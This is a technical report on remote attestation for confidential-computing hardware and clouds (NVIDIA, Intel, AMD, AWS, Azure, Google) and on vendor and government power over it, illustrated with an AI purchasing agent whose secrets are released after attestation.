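Anyone could once use these services without an account. IETF's *NVIDIA endorsement distribution API* shows a plain web request from April 2025 that returned a complete manifest. NVIDIA then announced that it would require API keys for NRAS, the manifest service and the status service from 15 August 2025. In the same notice, it said that requests without a valid key would face rate limits that "significantly reduce service performance", and promised free research access and commercial licences.

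The notice left it unclear whether a request without a key would fail or only be slow. NVIDIA's *Authentication Key Generation* now describes a service key as required for all three services, so anyone building a verifier should plan on needing one. The account holder chooses each key's expiry date. If a start-up forgets to renew its key, its broker could stop accepting sound GPUs.

Under the current terms, dated 4 September 2026, NVIDIA (2026) allows free use for development but requires firms to buy a licence for commercial use before they offer a product. Paying customers get a service level agreement and must keep usage records until at least three years after the subscription ends. NVIDIA may audit those records, normally no more than once a year.

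One clause bars the start-up from blocking users who want to go directly to NVIDIA for attestation, so the purchasing company is free to check the GPU itself. The company would presumably need its own account.

NVIDIA's power to cut somebody off depends on whether they pay:

| Type of use | When NVIDIA may suspend or end access |
|---|---|
| Paid | Payment is overdue from the customer or its reseller; the customer seriously breaches the agreement or breaks the law; or NVIDIA reasonably judges that it must do so to comply with the law |
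| Free research service | At any time and for any reason |

The terms for paid use come from NVIDIA's software licence agreement, last changed in May (NVIDIA, 2026). A customer normally has 30 days to remedy a breach but only five to make an overdue payment, and NVIDIA may suspend access before those five days are up. A reseller's unpaid bill also counts, so a customer that has paid on time could still lose access. The provision on complying with the law could also let a government cut off attestation, a possibility covered in the later discussion of government power.

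NVIDIA's terms for free research use of the attestation service exclude production systems and provide no service level agreement (NVIDIA, 2025). They place the service under a general cloud agreement that lets NVIDIA end free offerings for any reason (NVIDIA, 2025). The newer terms license free development under the software agreement and do not mention the older research terms, so it is unclear which rules apply to a free account today.

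After a suspension, the GPU would still sign reports that anyone with NVIDIA's root certificate could verify. But the start-up could no longer get current certificate status or manifests for new firmware. If the company's broker depends on the start-up's key, the broker would soon have to accept stale data or withhold the payment credential.

### Passing the check with another computer's GPU

TEE.fail showed that attestation reports from two manufacturers may not be independent checks. Chuang and colleagues used a stolen Intel key and a genuine GPU report from another computer to get an unprotected language-model front end past NVIDIA's attestation, without needing to break any of NVIDIA's keys.

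A nonce does not prevent this, because the attacker can forward it to a distant GPU and send back its answer. In an honest system, software in the confidential VM links the GPU to the VM by opening an encrypted session with the GPU and adding the GPU's report to the processor's, as in the purchasing example. *C8s* (2026), a design for running confidential workloads across a cluster of servers, likewise puts the GPU's evidence into a combined report and treats the processor as the trust anchor.

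The broker relies on measured software in the VM to confirm that the GPU belongs to the VM, and it trusts that software because of the processor's report. An attacker who can forge the processor's report can put any GPU's report inside it. Requiring NVIDIA's signature as well as Intel's therefore protects against a fake GPU but gives little protection against a stolen Intel key.

Newer hardware improves the connection between the chips. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes encryption on the links between several GPUs and on the link to the processor, with the GPU releasing its session keys only after the attestation chain has passed. A customer still verifies this system with a TDX report and a separate NVIDIA report. Gu and colleagues mention a further feature, Trusted I/O, which is meant to let a processor admit a verified device directly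 into a VM's protected memory. It was unavailable on their test machine.

Having the GPU sign the identity of the VM attached to it would not fully solve the problem. Somebody with a stolen Intel key could connect a genuine GPU to an unprotected computer and forge that computer's attestation report. Whatever the GPU signs, the relying party still needs an uncompromised processor root of trust or some other evidence about the machine.

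*EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), a draft by engineers at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA, defines a common format for the results of joint TDX and GPU checks on Microsoft's Azure cloud. An optional field records whether all the components are provably bound to each other, with the values "true", "false" and "unknown". Under the draft, a relying party is expected to release secrets only if every component is bound and trusted, so a cautious broker should treat "unknown" or a missing field as it would "false" and reject the result.

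The field records a conclusion that the verifier still has to establish. The proposal also assumes that nobody adds a GPU after deployment and that GPUs do not share confidential data directly with one another. Models too large for one GPU usually depend on such sharing, so the format does not yet fit some of the systems that most need it. Kostal's July 2026 revision, *TDX+C-GPU EAR profile*, is still a draft.

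### What an outside auditor could verify

*Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), by the security firm CENSUS, describes the firm's attempt to check a complete system from a customer's position. CENSUS had early access to Google Cloud machines with Intel TDX processors and NVIDIA H100 GPUs. The basic attestation procedures worked as the vendors described, and the firm then tried to find out what the hashes in the attestation reports stood for.

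| Component | What CENSUS could verify | What it had to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Intel's Quoting Enclave | A copy built from Intel's source code had the expected hash | The processor that runs it |
| Intel's TDX module | The signed report contained its hash | That the hash matched particular source code, since Intel provided no way to reproduce it |
| Google's firmware for the VM | Google's tool reproduced the measurement | What the firmware does, since Google had not published the source |
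| The VM's operating system | At least one start-up measurement matched a value calculated in advance | Another measurement that CENSUS did not calculate |
| NVIDIA's GPU | NRAS confirmed its identity and firmware | NVIDIA's reference values and the contents of the firmware |

CENSUS also had to link the two attestations itself, because Intel's combined check did not yet work on Google Cloud. Its server, running inside the VM, created a certificate and put a hash of it in the TDX report together with the client's nonce. After verifying that report, the client connected to a second address, confirmed that it presented the same certificate, and received NVIDIA's token for the GPU. The method is sensible, but the server chose the nonce for the GPU check, so the client had to trust the measured software to request a fresh report and to use the right GPU.

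NVIDIA's deployment guide specified driver version 550, and the VM crashed when CENSUS installed version 565 in its tests. If NVIDIA revoked a driver's manifest, an operator therefore could not assume that the next version would work. CENSUS also tried to split the H100 into smaller isolated units but failed and could not determine why, so a small agent would have had to occupy a whole GPU.

Gu and colleagues read every address in the H100's main control region, as a hostile operator might. Confidential mode hid almost all of the region, but 1,042 locations still returned data, and NVIDIA has not published what they do. The researchers also found that the VM and the GPU encrypt the contents of their management commands but leave much of the accompanying information readable. An operator could alter parts of that information to reorder, repeat or drop commands. The researchers reported their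 findings to NVIDIA. A GPU with these weaknesses still passes attestation because it is running the firmware NVIDIA approved.

NVIDIA's contracts make this kind of examination harder. The software licence forbids customers from reverse engineering components that NVIDIA supplies only in binary form. The cloud agreement that covers the free research service requires customers to get NVIDIA's written approval before doing security testing and again before disclosing the results.

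## AWS, Microsoft and Google: the cloud provider as a second party to trust

Ideally, the cloud provider can cut the purchasing agent off but cannot forge its attestation report. The three largest clouds, AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, fall short of this because they all supply software or signatures that the check relies on. Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, put their market shares at 31, 20 and 12 percent. The company that owns the payment credential therefore has to trust the provider as well as the chipmaker. With AWS's own attestation system, it trusts the provider instead of the chipmaker.

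### AWS Nitro: a single signature from Amazon

A Nitro Enclave is an isolated virtual machine that AWS's hypervisor (the software that runs and separates virtual machines) creates alongside a customer's ordinary one. According to AWS's *Verifying the root of trust*, this hypervisor is also the root of trust. It issues the attestation report, which contains a hash of the enclave's image, hashes that identify the parent server and its access role, and optional fields for a nonce, a public key and other data.

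A broker checks one signature and one chain of certificates, which ends at an AWS root certificate valid for 30 years. The chain contains no certificate from Intel or AMD. AWS also instructs verifiers to turn off revocation-list checks, so a broker will detect an expired certificate but cannot use a revocation list to find out whether AWS has revoked one.

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the Ritual engineer's essay, calls Nitro the cleanest model of the three for anyone willing to trust the operator, but does not count it as a hardware TEE and says it has no memory encryption. AWS's *AMD SEV-SNP for Amazon EC2 instances* says that memory is always encrypted on newer processors, starting with AMD's Milan and Intel's Ice Lake. Encryption helps against someone who taps the memory, but AWS's hypervisor still controls the enclave. An enclave can keep the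 start-up's administrators away from the agent's secrets, but the start-up has only AWS's word that AWS cannot reach them.

AWS extended this model to whole servers in September 2025 with EC2 instance attestation, which works on ordinary virtual servers, including ones with GPUs (AWS, 2025). It relies on NitroTPM, AWS's virtual version of a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that records measurements and signs them. The customer builds a machine image and notes its hash. When a server starts from that image, NitroTPM records what loaded, and AWS's Key Management Service (KMS) can refuse to use a key unless that record matches the hash. AWS's *Validate a NitroTPM Attestation Document* shows that NitroTPM's signed reports are verified against the same kind of AWS root as an enclave's.

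The hash covers the applications as well as the boot process. AWS's *Attestable AMIs* warns that a software change that survives a restart will alter the measurement, and KMS will then no longer accept the server. An agent that installed a new tool on its own system disk could lose access to its keys at the next restart.

### AMD machines on AWS and the VLEK

AWS also rents SEV-SNP virtual machines, whose reports do lead back to a chipmaker. If a customer rents an entire physical server, the chip signs with its own VCEK. On a server that several customers share, it signs with a Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK), which AMD issues for AWS. Eisoldt and colleagues explain that AMD derives the VLEK from secret seeds that it keeps separately for each cloud provider. The report then identifies the cloud provider, whereas a VCEK report would identify the chip.

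Using a VLEK lets AWS move a customer's workload between servers without changing the signing identity, and gives the customer some evidence that the machine belongs to AWS. However, the customer can no longer approve individual chips, and anyone who stole a VLEK could presumably impersonate AWS's AMD machines in general.

That risk is real because AWS offers SEV-SNP only on Milan processors, the generation from which Shen and Qin extracted the root seed. AWS's *Attest an Amazon EC2 instance with AMD SEV-SNP* names Milan as the supported model for dedicated servers and uses Milan certificates for shared ones. A customer who stops trusting AMD's Milan root therefore can't use SEV-SNP on AWS. The customer could instead accept a Milan report only if it is signed with AWS's VLEK. This should exclude forgeries made with a second-hand Milan chip, since the attacker would need a chip on which AWS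 had loaded its key, but it would not exclude forgeries by a dishonest AWS administrator.

The shared option is available only in Ohio and Ireland and adds 10 percent to the standard hourly price. Dedicated servers have no surcharge and are available in every commercial region, but AWS updates their firmware only when it allocates them. A customer who needs a firmware security fix has to give up the server and request another.

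### Azure: Microsoft's software between the chip and the customer

Azure runs a layer of Microsoft software, called a paravisor, inside each confidential VM and beneath the customer's operating system. The paravisor provides a virtual TPM (vTPM). As Microsoft describes the design, the evidence comes in two linked parts:

- The AMD or Intel processor signs a hardware report with measurements of the paravisor and the boot firmware. The report also covers the vTPM's public key.
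- The vTPM signs measurements of the customer's operating system, and a Microsoft certificate authority certifies the vTPM's key.

The chipmaker's signature therefore covers Microsoft's code, which measures the customer's. A faulty or malicious paravisor could falsely report that any operating system was running. Microsoft has published the source of its newer paravisor, OpenHCL, and Phoronix's *Microsoft Open-Sources Rust-Written OpenHCL For Running Confidential Intel/AMD VMs* reported at the time that Azure already used it. But the Ritual engineer points out that outsiders cannot build that source and match the result to the paravisor running on Azure, so they have to compare the measurement with a value from Microsoft.

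Most customers leave the checking to Microsoft Azure Attestation, which evaluates the evidence against a policy the customer can write and returns a signed token. Microsoft runs the critical parts of this service in an SGX enclave to keep its own staff out of the TCB. Customers can verify the enclave's attestation report, but they must ask Azure support for the value that identifies Microsoft's signing key. This value changes when Microsoft replaces its signing certificates, and Microsoft gives two months' notice. Eisoldt and colleagues add that the service's code is closed, so customers cannot rebuild it to calculate its measurement themselves.

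A customer can send the evidence to a different verifier but cannot avoid Microsoft's service entirely. Each time an AMD confidential VM starts, Azure sends the VM's hardware report to Azure Attestation, and the resulting token releases the keys that unlock the vTPM's stored state and the system disk. If the check fails, the VM does not start. Microsoft's FAQ calls this process "opaque to the user". During a regional outage, Azure redirects requests to a paired region, but existing connections fail and customers cannot create attestation providers in the affected region.

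Intel's decision to end SGX will eventually affect this service as well. Microsoft's documentation already lists an AMD confidential VM as an alternative place to run it, so the company could probably move it there.

### Google: direct reports, closed firmware and a host registry

Google adds no paravisor. A confidential VM on Google Cloud can request a report directly from the AMD or Intel hardware, and the customer can check the report with open-source tools. Google supplies the chipmakers' signed certificates from a cache.

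Google's Confidential VMs boot with the company's own firmware, which it manages for security, performance and stability, according to Google Cloud's *Verify a Confidential VM instance's firmware*. Google publishes each version as a binary with a signed list of expected measurements. Outsiders can confirm that a VM runs the version Google signed, but they cannot rebuild the firmware because the source is closed, as CENSUS also found.

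The Ritual engineer describes another way around the firmware check. When a VM starts, the host passes it tables that describe the virtual hardware. These can contain code, which the VM's operating system runs with access to protected memory. An attack called BadAML exploits this, and the security company Edgeless Systems reproduced it on an SEV-SNP server. According to the essay, Google publishes no signed reference values for the tables, so the firmware can match its expected hash while the host supplies malicious code in the tables.

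#### Differences between Google's products

How much the chipmaker attests depends on the product. Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview* classes TDX as hardware attested because Intel's module holds all the measurements. With SEV-SNP, AMD's chip measures only the launch, and a vTPM that Google controls records the rest. With SEV, AMD's older technology, Google's vTPM and firmware do all the measuring and AMD's processor only encrypts the memory.

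A start-up that chooses a Google Cloud server for its GPU may not realize that the choice also determines what the VM's attestation depends on. In August 2026 Google Cloud made a confidential machine with an NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 generally available. That machine uses SEV, so its VM attestation depends on software that Google controls. Google's smaller H100 machine uses TDX, so Intel's hardware attests the VM.

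Confidential Space is a more managed product that runs the customer's containers (packaged programs) on a Google operating system image. Its usual verifier is Google Cloud Attestation, which issues a Google-signed token. Google Cloud sets the reference values and evaluation policy for that service. Google Cloud's *Confidential Space release notes* show that an image from May 2026 added support for Intel Trust Authority as an independent verifier.

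#### Tying a report to a Google data centre

Until recently, a TDX report from Google contained no evidence that the machine was in a Google data centre. The Ritual engineer noted that anyone could download Google's firmware, start it on a server in a basement and obtain a report that looked the same. Google has since addressed this for TDX. Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* sets out the check:

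1. The verifier takes the processor's identifier from the PCK certificate in the report.
2. It looks up that identifier in a public registry of Google's hosts. The record gives the host's location and the date when Google last provisioned its attestation certificates.
3. It compares another field in the report with a hash of the customer's project number, zone and instance number. A report from somebody else's VM fails this comparison.

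Flashbots, which builds TDX services for the Ethereum blockchain, has added the check to its verification library. Flashbots welcomes the feature because customers can use it now, but would prefer a method that any hosting company could adopt, such as Intel's planned Platform Ownership Endorsement.

The lookup excludes an attacker with a private server, even one who has stolen that server's PCK, but not someone who steals a key from a Google host, because the registry lists that host. The record in Google's example also has no signature of its own, so a customer who may later have to prove the machine's location should save evidence that the record came from Google.

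### The trade between location and independence

The paper *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes pairing the chipmaker's root of trust with a second one from the infrastructure's owner. The cloud provider knows where its machines are, so it is the obvious party to supply the second root. The paper is separate from the registry of the same name, which Secret Network and others support.

| Machine | Evidence about the software | Evidence of who hosts it | What outsiders cannot rebuild or inspect |
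|---|---|---|---|
| AWS with Nitro attestation | AWS's signature | The same signature | AWS's hypervisor |
| AWS with SEV-SNP, shared server | AMD's report, covering the boot firmware | The VLEK that AMD issued for AWS | The operating system image after AWS's tool has changed it |
| Azure confidential VM | AMD's or Intel's report on the paravisor, and the vTPM's on the operating system | Microsoft's certificate for the vTPM | The running paravisor |
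| Google with TDX | Intel's report | Google's host registry | Google's boot firmware |

After the WireTap and TEE.fail attacks, evidence of where a machine is hosted is very valuable, but relying on it makes the cloud provider's signing key or registry another root of trust. Whoever controls that key or registry can falsely claim that the provider hosts a machine that is elsewhere.

Anyone who controls AWS's Nitro signing keys can forge an entire attestation report. Someone who controlled only Google's registry could add a false host but would still need a key certified by Intel. Google itself has more power because it also writes the firmware, and Microsoft has similar power through the paravisor. The Ritual engineer concludes that customers of all three clouds end up trusting the operator.

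The chipmaker's report still has some value. If Google or Microsoft replaced its code with a malicious version, the measurement would change, and a customer who had recorded the old value would notice. The customer might well accept the provider's explanation that the change was a routine update, but the provider would have left evidence to investigate.

A provider's signature probably makes the purchasing company safer overall, because that company mainly distrusts the start-up. A company that wants to keep its data from the cloud provider gains much less.

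### The ACSAC study of confidential VMs

In *A Cloudy View on Trust Relationships of CVMs*, presented at the 2025 Annual Computer Security Applications Conference, Eisoldt, Galanou and colleagues (2026) tested how far customers can avoid trusting the provider. They examined SEV-SNP virtual machines on all three clouds, TDX machines on Google and confidential containers on Azure. For each, they asked whether the customer could identify a particular VM, reproduce its measurements and verify everything in the TCB.

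No service let the customer verify the whole TCB. AWS came closest on firmware, because it publishes the source and the researchers could reproduce the measurement. However, the measurement covered nothing loaded after the firmware. A closed AWS tool also modified the customer's disk image before launch, and the customer could not export the modified image to calculate its hash.

Only Google's TDX machines had launch measurements specific enough to identify the customer's VM. On the others, many customers could share the same measured firmware, so an attacker could present a tampered VM in place of the right one. Azure's containers had a different weakness. AMD's report included the customer's rules on which programs could run, but a closed Microsoft system enforced those rules.

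The researchers conclude that, strictly speaking, these services are unnecessary because customers must still trust the provider. This goes too far as general advice, since the services still protect against other tenants and many intruders. The researchers also mention groups of companies that pool data and worry about each other more than about the cloud. But the conclusion matters for customers who must exclude the provider by technical means. In Germany, the certification body gematik requires this for uses such as electronic patient records.

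Several details have changed since the preprint of March 2025, but none of the changes removes the provider's own software from the chain. AWS's instance attestation now measures the operating system, although the researchers would not count it because AWS is the root of trust. They also criticised Azure for caching the hardware report at start-up without any data from the verifier. The hardware report in Microsoft's current design covers a 64-byte field for the user's own data, so a verifier should now be able to insert a nonce. The study left out Azure's TDX machines, which were then in preview. Russinovich (2026), Azure's chief technology officer, lists them among its products.

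### Moving the purchasing agent from AWS to Azure

Customers notice lock-in when they try to switch cloud providers. Suppose the start-up built the purchasing agent on an AWS GPU server with instance attestation and now wants to move it to an Azure confidential VM with an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100. The agent's code may need few changes, but the start-up has to rebuild the agent's attestation.

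| Part | On AWS | On Azure |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements | The hash of an AWS machine image | Microsoft's value for the paravisor, and vTPM values for a new disk image |
| Verifier | One certificate chain to AWS's root | AMD's chain, Microsoft's certificate for the vTPM, and the link between the two reports |
| Token format | AWS's binary attestation document | A token from Azure Attestation, or the hardware and vTPM evidence itself |
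| Key-release rules | KMS conditions on the image's measurements | Azure Key Vault or Managed HSM rules that rely on Microsoft's token |
| Audit evidence | Saved AWS documents and a code audit tied to the old hash | Saved tokens or reports and an audit tied to the new measurements |

The start-up has to build a new image for Azure, and the image's measured hash will differ even if the agent's code is identical. If an auditor approved the old hash, the auditor must confirm that the new image contains the same code. The customer's broker needs the new reference values before the agent moves.

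**Verifier.** The start-up cannot finish the move until the purchasing company, and every other customer that checks the agent for itself, has also changed its broker. The purchasing company will then depend on AMD's certificates, which the AWS check did not involve. If its broker starts to check the H100, the company will also depend on NVIDIA's services and their access terms.

Azure Attestation could spare the start-up much of the work on evidence formats, but its tokens contain different fields from AWS's attestation documents, so the start-up must rewrite the rules that read them. It must also move the keys that protect its model and stored data. If it cannot export a key from KMS, it has to decrypt the data on AWS and encrypt it again under an Azure key. While both versions of the agent are running, the start-up has to accept attestations from both clouds, so an attacker needs to defeat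 only the weaker of the two.

Old AWS attestation documents remain useful as audit evidence if the start-up keeps AWS's root certificate and a record of which software image each hash identified. For Azure, the start-up should save the signing certificate with each token, since Microsoft changes its certificates over time. A customer who later disputes a payment could then check which software was running on either cloud.

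Most of this work would still be necessary with the same processor brand. A comparison presented at FOSDEM (2026), an open-source software conference, shows that the combination of keys, interfaces and tools that SEV-SNP customers need varies by cloud. Google and the Japanese provider Sakura use VCEKs and let the VM request a report from AMD's hardware, while Azure's customers go through the vTPM.

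Customers who stay on one cloud also have maintenance to do. In June 2025, remote attestation stopped working on Google's SEV-SNP and TDX machines for two new operating system releases, including Ubuntu 25.04, and Google told customers to use earlier releases. In October, Google warned that a firmware update had changed the format of AMD's attestation reports and might break older verification software.

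### What common formats and tools carry across

Two formats from the Internet Engineering Task Force reduce the rewriting. The Entity Attestation Token (EAT) standardises how software expresses claims about a machine, and Google Cloud Attestation's tokens follow it. The Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM) is a similar standard for reference values and endorsements. Google still publishes its firmware measurements in its own format, and the Ritual engineer says the company would have to convert them to use CoRIM.

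If several clouds use a common format, one program can read all their reports, but the relying party must still decide which providers to trust. Huawei Cloud encodes and signs its enclave reports in the same way as AWS, so much of the same code could process both. However, Huawei's reports chain to Huawei's root, so a broker that trusts only AWS would correctly reject them.

The meaning of a standard measurement field can depend on the cloud provider. TPMs store measurements in numbered registers, and register 0 normally covers the full boot firmware. According to Google Cloud's *Confidential VM measurement register contents*, Google leaves the full firmware out of this register so that updates do not disrupt attestation. A rule that requires a fixed value in register 0 would detect a firmware change on a machine that follows the standard but could miss one on a Google Cloud VM.

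Independent verifiers also have to handle these differences. To send Azure vTPM evidence to Intel Trust Authority, users must set the provider to "azure" and supply the handle of a key that Microsoft's paravisor created. Phala's toolkit reads Intel's registers on Google Cloud but needs a separate mechanism for AWS Nitro. In *AMD SEV-SNP Launch Measurement Verification*, a question on Google's developer forum, staaason reports that common tools for calculating SEV-SNP measurements supported AWS but not Google's virtual machines.

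Open-source verifiers can still save a lot of work. Red Hat sells a supported version of Trustee, the key broker that NVIDIA also recommends, alongside confidential containers. It offers the containers for Azure and, as a preview, for a customer's own Intel and AMD servers. A company could keep its secrets and approval rules in the broker and confine the cloud-specific code to small adapters. One adapter might check an AWS document and another an Azure token, and both would report that "purchasing agent, version 12" was running. The move to Azure would require a new adapter and new reference values, but the rule that releases the payment credential could stay the same.

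An agent can also use attestation on one cloud to reach resources on another. NCC Group (2025), a security firm, reviewed a version of Confidential Space that connected TDX machines on Google with Intel's verifier and AWS's access-control service. This would let the start-up keep some data on AWS while running the agent on Google. It would not reduce the number of parties the start-up trusted, because AWS would need to accept an attestation result from Google or Intel.

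### The providers' case for managed attestation

The providers argue that most customers should not build all this themselves. Google told TechRepublic that its service saves customers time and money compared with using a third-party verifier or developing their own. Microsoft points to high availability, a single system for many kinds of hardware, and the enclave that protects the service from its own operators. These are real advantages. A small company that writes its own verifier could easily forget to check the link between the vTPM and the hardware report, and would then accept evidence from two different machines.

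The providers also have good reason to insert their own software. Google manages its firmware centrally, partly so that an update does not suddenly make customers' workloads fail attestation. Azure's vTPM gives Windows and Linux the same interface on AMD and Intel processors. A start-up could therefore change chipmakers within Azure with relatively little rewriting, although the same design makes it harder to leave Azure. Microsoft says it is working to shrink the TCB of its confidential workloads, including through enclaves that isolate a single application.

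A managed verifier is a sensible choice for a company that already trusts the cloud provider and has nobody to maintain its own verifier. The company can still decide what to accept, by writing the policy that Azure Attestation applies or, on Google, by setting conditions that the claims in Google's token must meet before it releases a secret. It should also keep the original hardware evidence, where the service provides it, so that another verifier can check the provider's result later.

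## Governments: legal and political power over the vendors

Whichever of the three large clouds the purchasing agent runs on, its attestation depends on American companies, and governments can give those companies orders. Suppose the company that owns the payment credential is French. Its broker can detect many kinds of tampering by the start-up, but not a forgery that a US court has secretly ordered Intel to assist. A state could use four different powers:

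- It could obtain keys that a vendor stores and forge attestation reports with them.
- It could compel a vendor to sign altered firmware or a false certificate.
- It could make a vendor withhold certificates, online services or hardware.
- It could gain physical access to the machines.

Governments have used or sought all four with other technologies. The only well-documented use against vendors of attestation hardware is restricting chip exports.

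### The secrets that vendors keep

A government can seize only what a vendor still has. The available documents support a narrower claim than the common one that Intel and AMD keep every chip's root key.

| Secret | Does the vendor have it after manufacture? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Intel root provisioning key, server with one processor | Yes, according to older accounts | Older Intel documents |
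| Intel platform provisioning keys, server with several processors | Stored or used briefly, depending on how the operator registers | Current Intel documents |
| Intel root seal key | No | Intel's own statement |
| AMD chip secret behind the VCEK | Probably, or something equivalent | Inference from AMD's certificate service |
| AMD seeds behind the VLEKs | Yes | Documentation of AMD's key system |

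An Intel processor with SGX has two root secrets. The provisioning key is the basis for the PCK and therefore for attestation, while the seal key protects data an enclave saves to disk. *SinClave* (2023), a paper on SGX attestation, explains that Intel generates the provisioning key and that its provisioning service stores a copy. According to older Intel documents described by Heise, Intel keeps this copy in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device for holding keys. Heise adds that Intel no longer documents the key.

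Intel says it removes all traces of the seal key from its systems after burning it into the processor. According to *SinClave*, however, the processor generates the key itself, so Intel never knows it. Customers cannot verify either account.

On a server with several processors, the processors generate shared platform keys at random when they first start together. Intel therefore has no copy from the factory and receives one only when the operator registers the server. With direct registration, Intel stores the encrypted keys. With indirect registration, Intel uses them just long enough to issue a certificate and keeps only descriptive data, so the operator must save the registration file and submit it again for each new certificate. An Intel employee confirmed on the company's support forum that only the provisioning root keys go to Intel and the root seal keys stay on the server.

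The PCK certificate shows which method the operator chose. Its "Cached Keys" flag, defined in a certificate specification from Intel (2020), is true if Intel stores the server's root keys. The operator cannot reverse the flag for existing keys, but can create new keys with a factory reset and register them indirectly. A broker could reject certificates with the flag set to true. This rule would impose little burden, but it relies on Intel to delete the keys as promised, and a court could order Intel to start keeping them.

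Intel needs the keys to calculate the public half of each PCK, which its service derives from the stored root keys, according to Intel's interface documentation. With elliptic-curve signatures, software normally computes the public key from the private one, so Intel can probably compute a server's private PCK as well, at least while it has the root keys. Nothing in its documents suggests that it signs reports with private keys computed this way.

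AMD publishes less. Asad and colleagues write that only the secrets fused into a chip can compute its VCEKs, yet the IETF description of AMD's service explains that it certifies these keys for outsiders. AMD could in theory do this without keeping a secret, by calculating all the public keys during manufacture. For a Milan chip, however, the service takes the version numbers of the bootloader, the Secure Processor's operating system, the SEV firmware and the microcode. If each runs from 0 to 255, there are about 4.3 billion combinations, and the public keys would fill some 412 gigabytes per chip. Keeping a 32-byte secret is far simpler. That secret need not be the root itself, because AMD could discard the root and keep a seed a few hashes further down the chain, which would serve for every firmware version it expects to release. It is therefore unproven that AMD keeps every chip's root,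 but it very likely keeps a secret that would let it sign as the chip.

The VLEK case is clearer because AMD does keep the seeds. *AMD SEV PKI*, documentation from the German confidential-computing firm enclaive, confirms this. AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) describes a system of hardware security modules from which cloud providers request certificates and key material. A government that obtained the seeds AMD keeps for AWS could presumably forge attestation reports from AWS's shared AMD servers.

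Both vendors also control their root certificate keys, but a copy of a real chip's secret is more useful for a covert, targeted forgery, because even a broker that accepts only listed chips would accept the forged report. Neither the root keys nor the chip's secret can decrypt a confidential VM's memory, since the processor creates a temporary key for each VM. The state would therefore have to use the forged report to trick a broker into releasing new secrets.

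### Orders to surrender keys

The CLOUD Act and national security letters, which usually come up in discussions of US surveillance, are poorly suited to obtaining a chipmaker's keys. The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires providers of communication and remote computing services to hand over customer data they control, even if they store it abroad. It plainly covers AWS, Microsoft and Google, but Intel does not act as such a provider when it makes processors, and a provisioning key is not a customer's data. National security letters let the FBI demand information without a judge's approval and usually forbid the recipient from telling anyone, but the main statute for communications providers covers subscriber and billing records.

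A search warrant, a subpoena or an order under foreign-intelligence law is more plausible. In 2013 the FBI wanted to monitor one account at Lavabit, a small encrypted-email provider, and obtained orders requiring the company to surrender the private key that protected all its customers' connections. The owner eventually handed over the key and closed the service. In 2014 an appeals court upheld the contempt finding against him on procedural grounds and did not decide whether the government was entitled to the key.

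Intelligence agencies may also steal keys. In February 2015 The Intercept reported, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that British and American agencies had broken into Gemalto, a SIM card maker, to collect the cards' secret keys. Gemalto replied that an operation had probably taken place but could not have led to a massive theft. SIM makers had the same exposure as Intel and AMD, because the system worked only if a second party had a copy of each device's secret.

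No government is publicly known to have obtained Intel's or AMD's attestation secrets. This is weak evidence that none has, because orders to hand over such secrets often forbid the company from disclosing the order.

### Orders to sign something false

A properly configured HSM does not export its keys, so a government might instead order the vendor to sign with them. The closest precedent is the dispute over an iPhone in San Bernardino. In February 2016 a US magistrate judge ordered Apple, under the All Writs Act of 1789, to write and sign software that would remove the phone's limits on passcode guesses. Apple objected, and a judge in New York refused a similar request in another case. The government dropped the San Bernardino case in March after somebody else unlocked the phone, so US courts have never settled whether a company must sign code against its will.

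Other countries have more explicit laws. Australia's Assistance and Access Act of 2018 lets the government issue secret notices requiring technical help from component makers as well as communications firms, although a notice may not require them to build in a systemic weakness. Britain can issue comparable notices under its Investigatory Powers Act. China's National Intelligence Law obliges organisations to cooperate with intelligence work. European Cloud Providers and Users' *EUCS* (2024) cites the Chinese law and the CLOUD Act, and asks the EU to require protection from foreign access at the highest level of its planned cloud certification.

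What a compelled signature would achieve depends on what the vendor signs:

- A false PCK certificate would let a state run an ordinary computer that passes as a TDX server, without altering any firmware.
- False patch data could label a vulnerable server UpToDate for one customer while everyone else received the correct data.
- An altered TDX module would have a different measurement, which a broker could notice if it had recorded the old one.
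- Altered AMD firmware might leave no trace in the report, because AMD can sign two builds with the same version number.

These are inferences from how the systems work, and no public case shows a vendor doing any of them.

### Cutting off certificates, services and hardware

Governments use this power openly. The US Commerce Department can restrict a product by sending its maker a letter, without first publishing a rule. In April 2025 it used such a letter to require NVIDIA to get a licence to sell the H20 GPU to China. Sanctions can also stop online services abruptly. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, after the European Union sanctioned the refiner. Microsoft restored them about a week later, after Nayara went to court.

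An order covering attestation would leave the processors running but gradually stop them from attesting. If the French company's broker rejects expired data, GPU checks could stop within about a day and Intel checks within 30 days. AMD checks could continue for years on saved certificates, until a firmware update required a new one.

Under the design in Intel's registration guide, an organization other than Intel could in principle run a registration service. Each server belongs to one registration authority and can switch to another by generating new platform keys. A European body could apparently act as a registration authority, but it would need Intel's database of genuine processors, and every broker would have to accept its certificates.

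NVIDIA's licence already allows the company to suspend access if it reasonably judges that the law requires this. No government is publicly known to have ordered a vendor to refuse attestation certificates while leaving the hardware in use.

### Physical access to servers

The country where a server stands matters more here than the chipmaker's nationality. French police with a warrant can enter a data centre in Paris whether it contains Intel or AMD machines. Intelligence agencies can also intercept equipment on its way to the customer. A leaked 2010 document that the journalist Glenn Greenwald published in 2014 describes NSA staff opening shipments of network equipment, installing implants and sending the packages on.

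An agency could install a device such as DDRop in the same way, although nobody has shown that any agency has done so. Hosting the agent in France would make physical access harder for the United States, but Intel would be just as exposed to an order from a US court.

### The French and German positions

France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, published its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* in October 2025. The paper lists four possible attackers: another tenant, a malicious administrator, somebody with physical access, and the manufacturer or a member of its supply chain. ANSSI's last category includes anyone with great power to coerce suppliers. Confidential computing assumes an honest manufacturer, so it is not designed to withstand a state that coerces the manufacturer.

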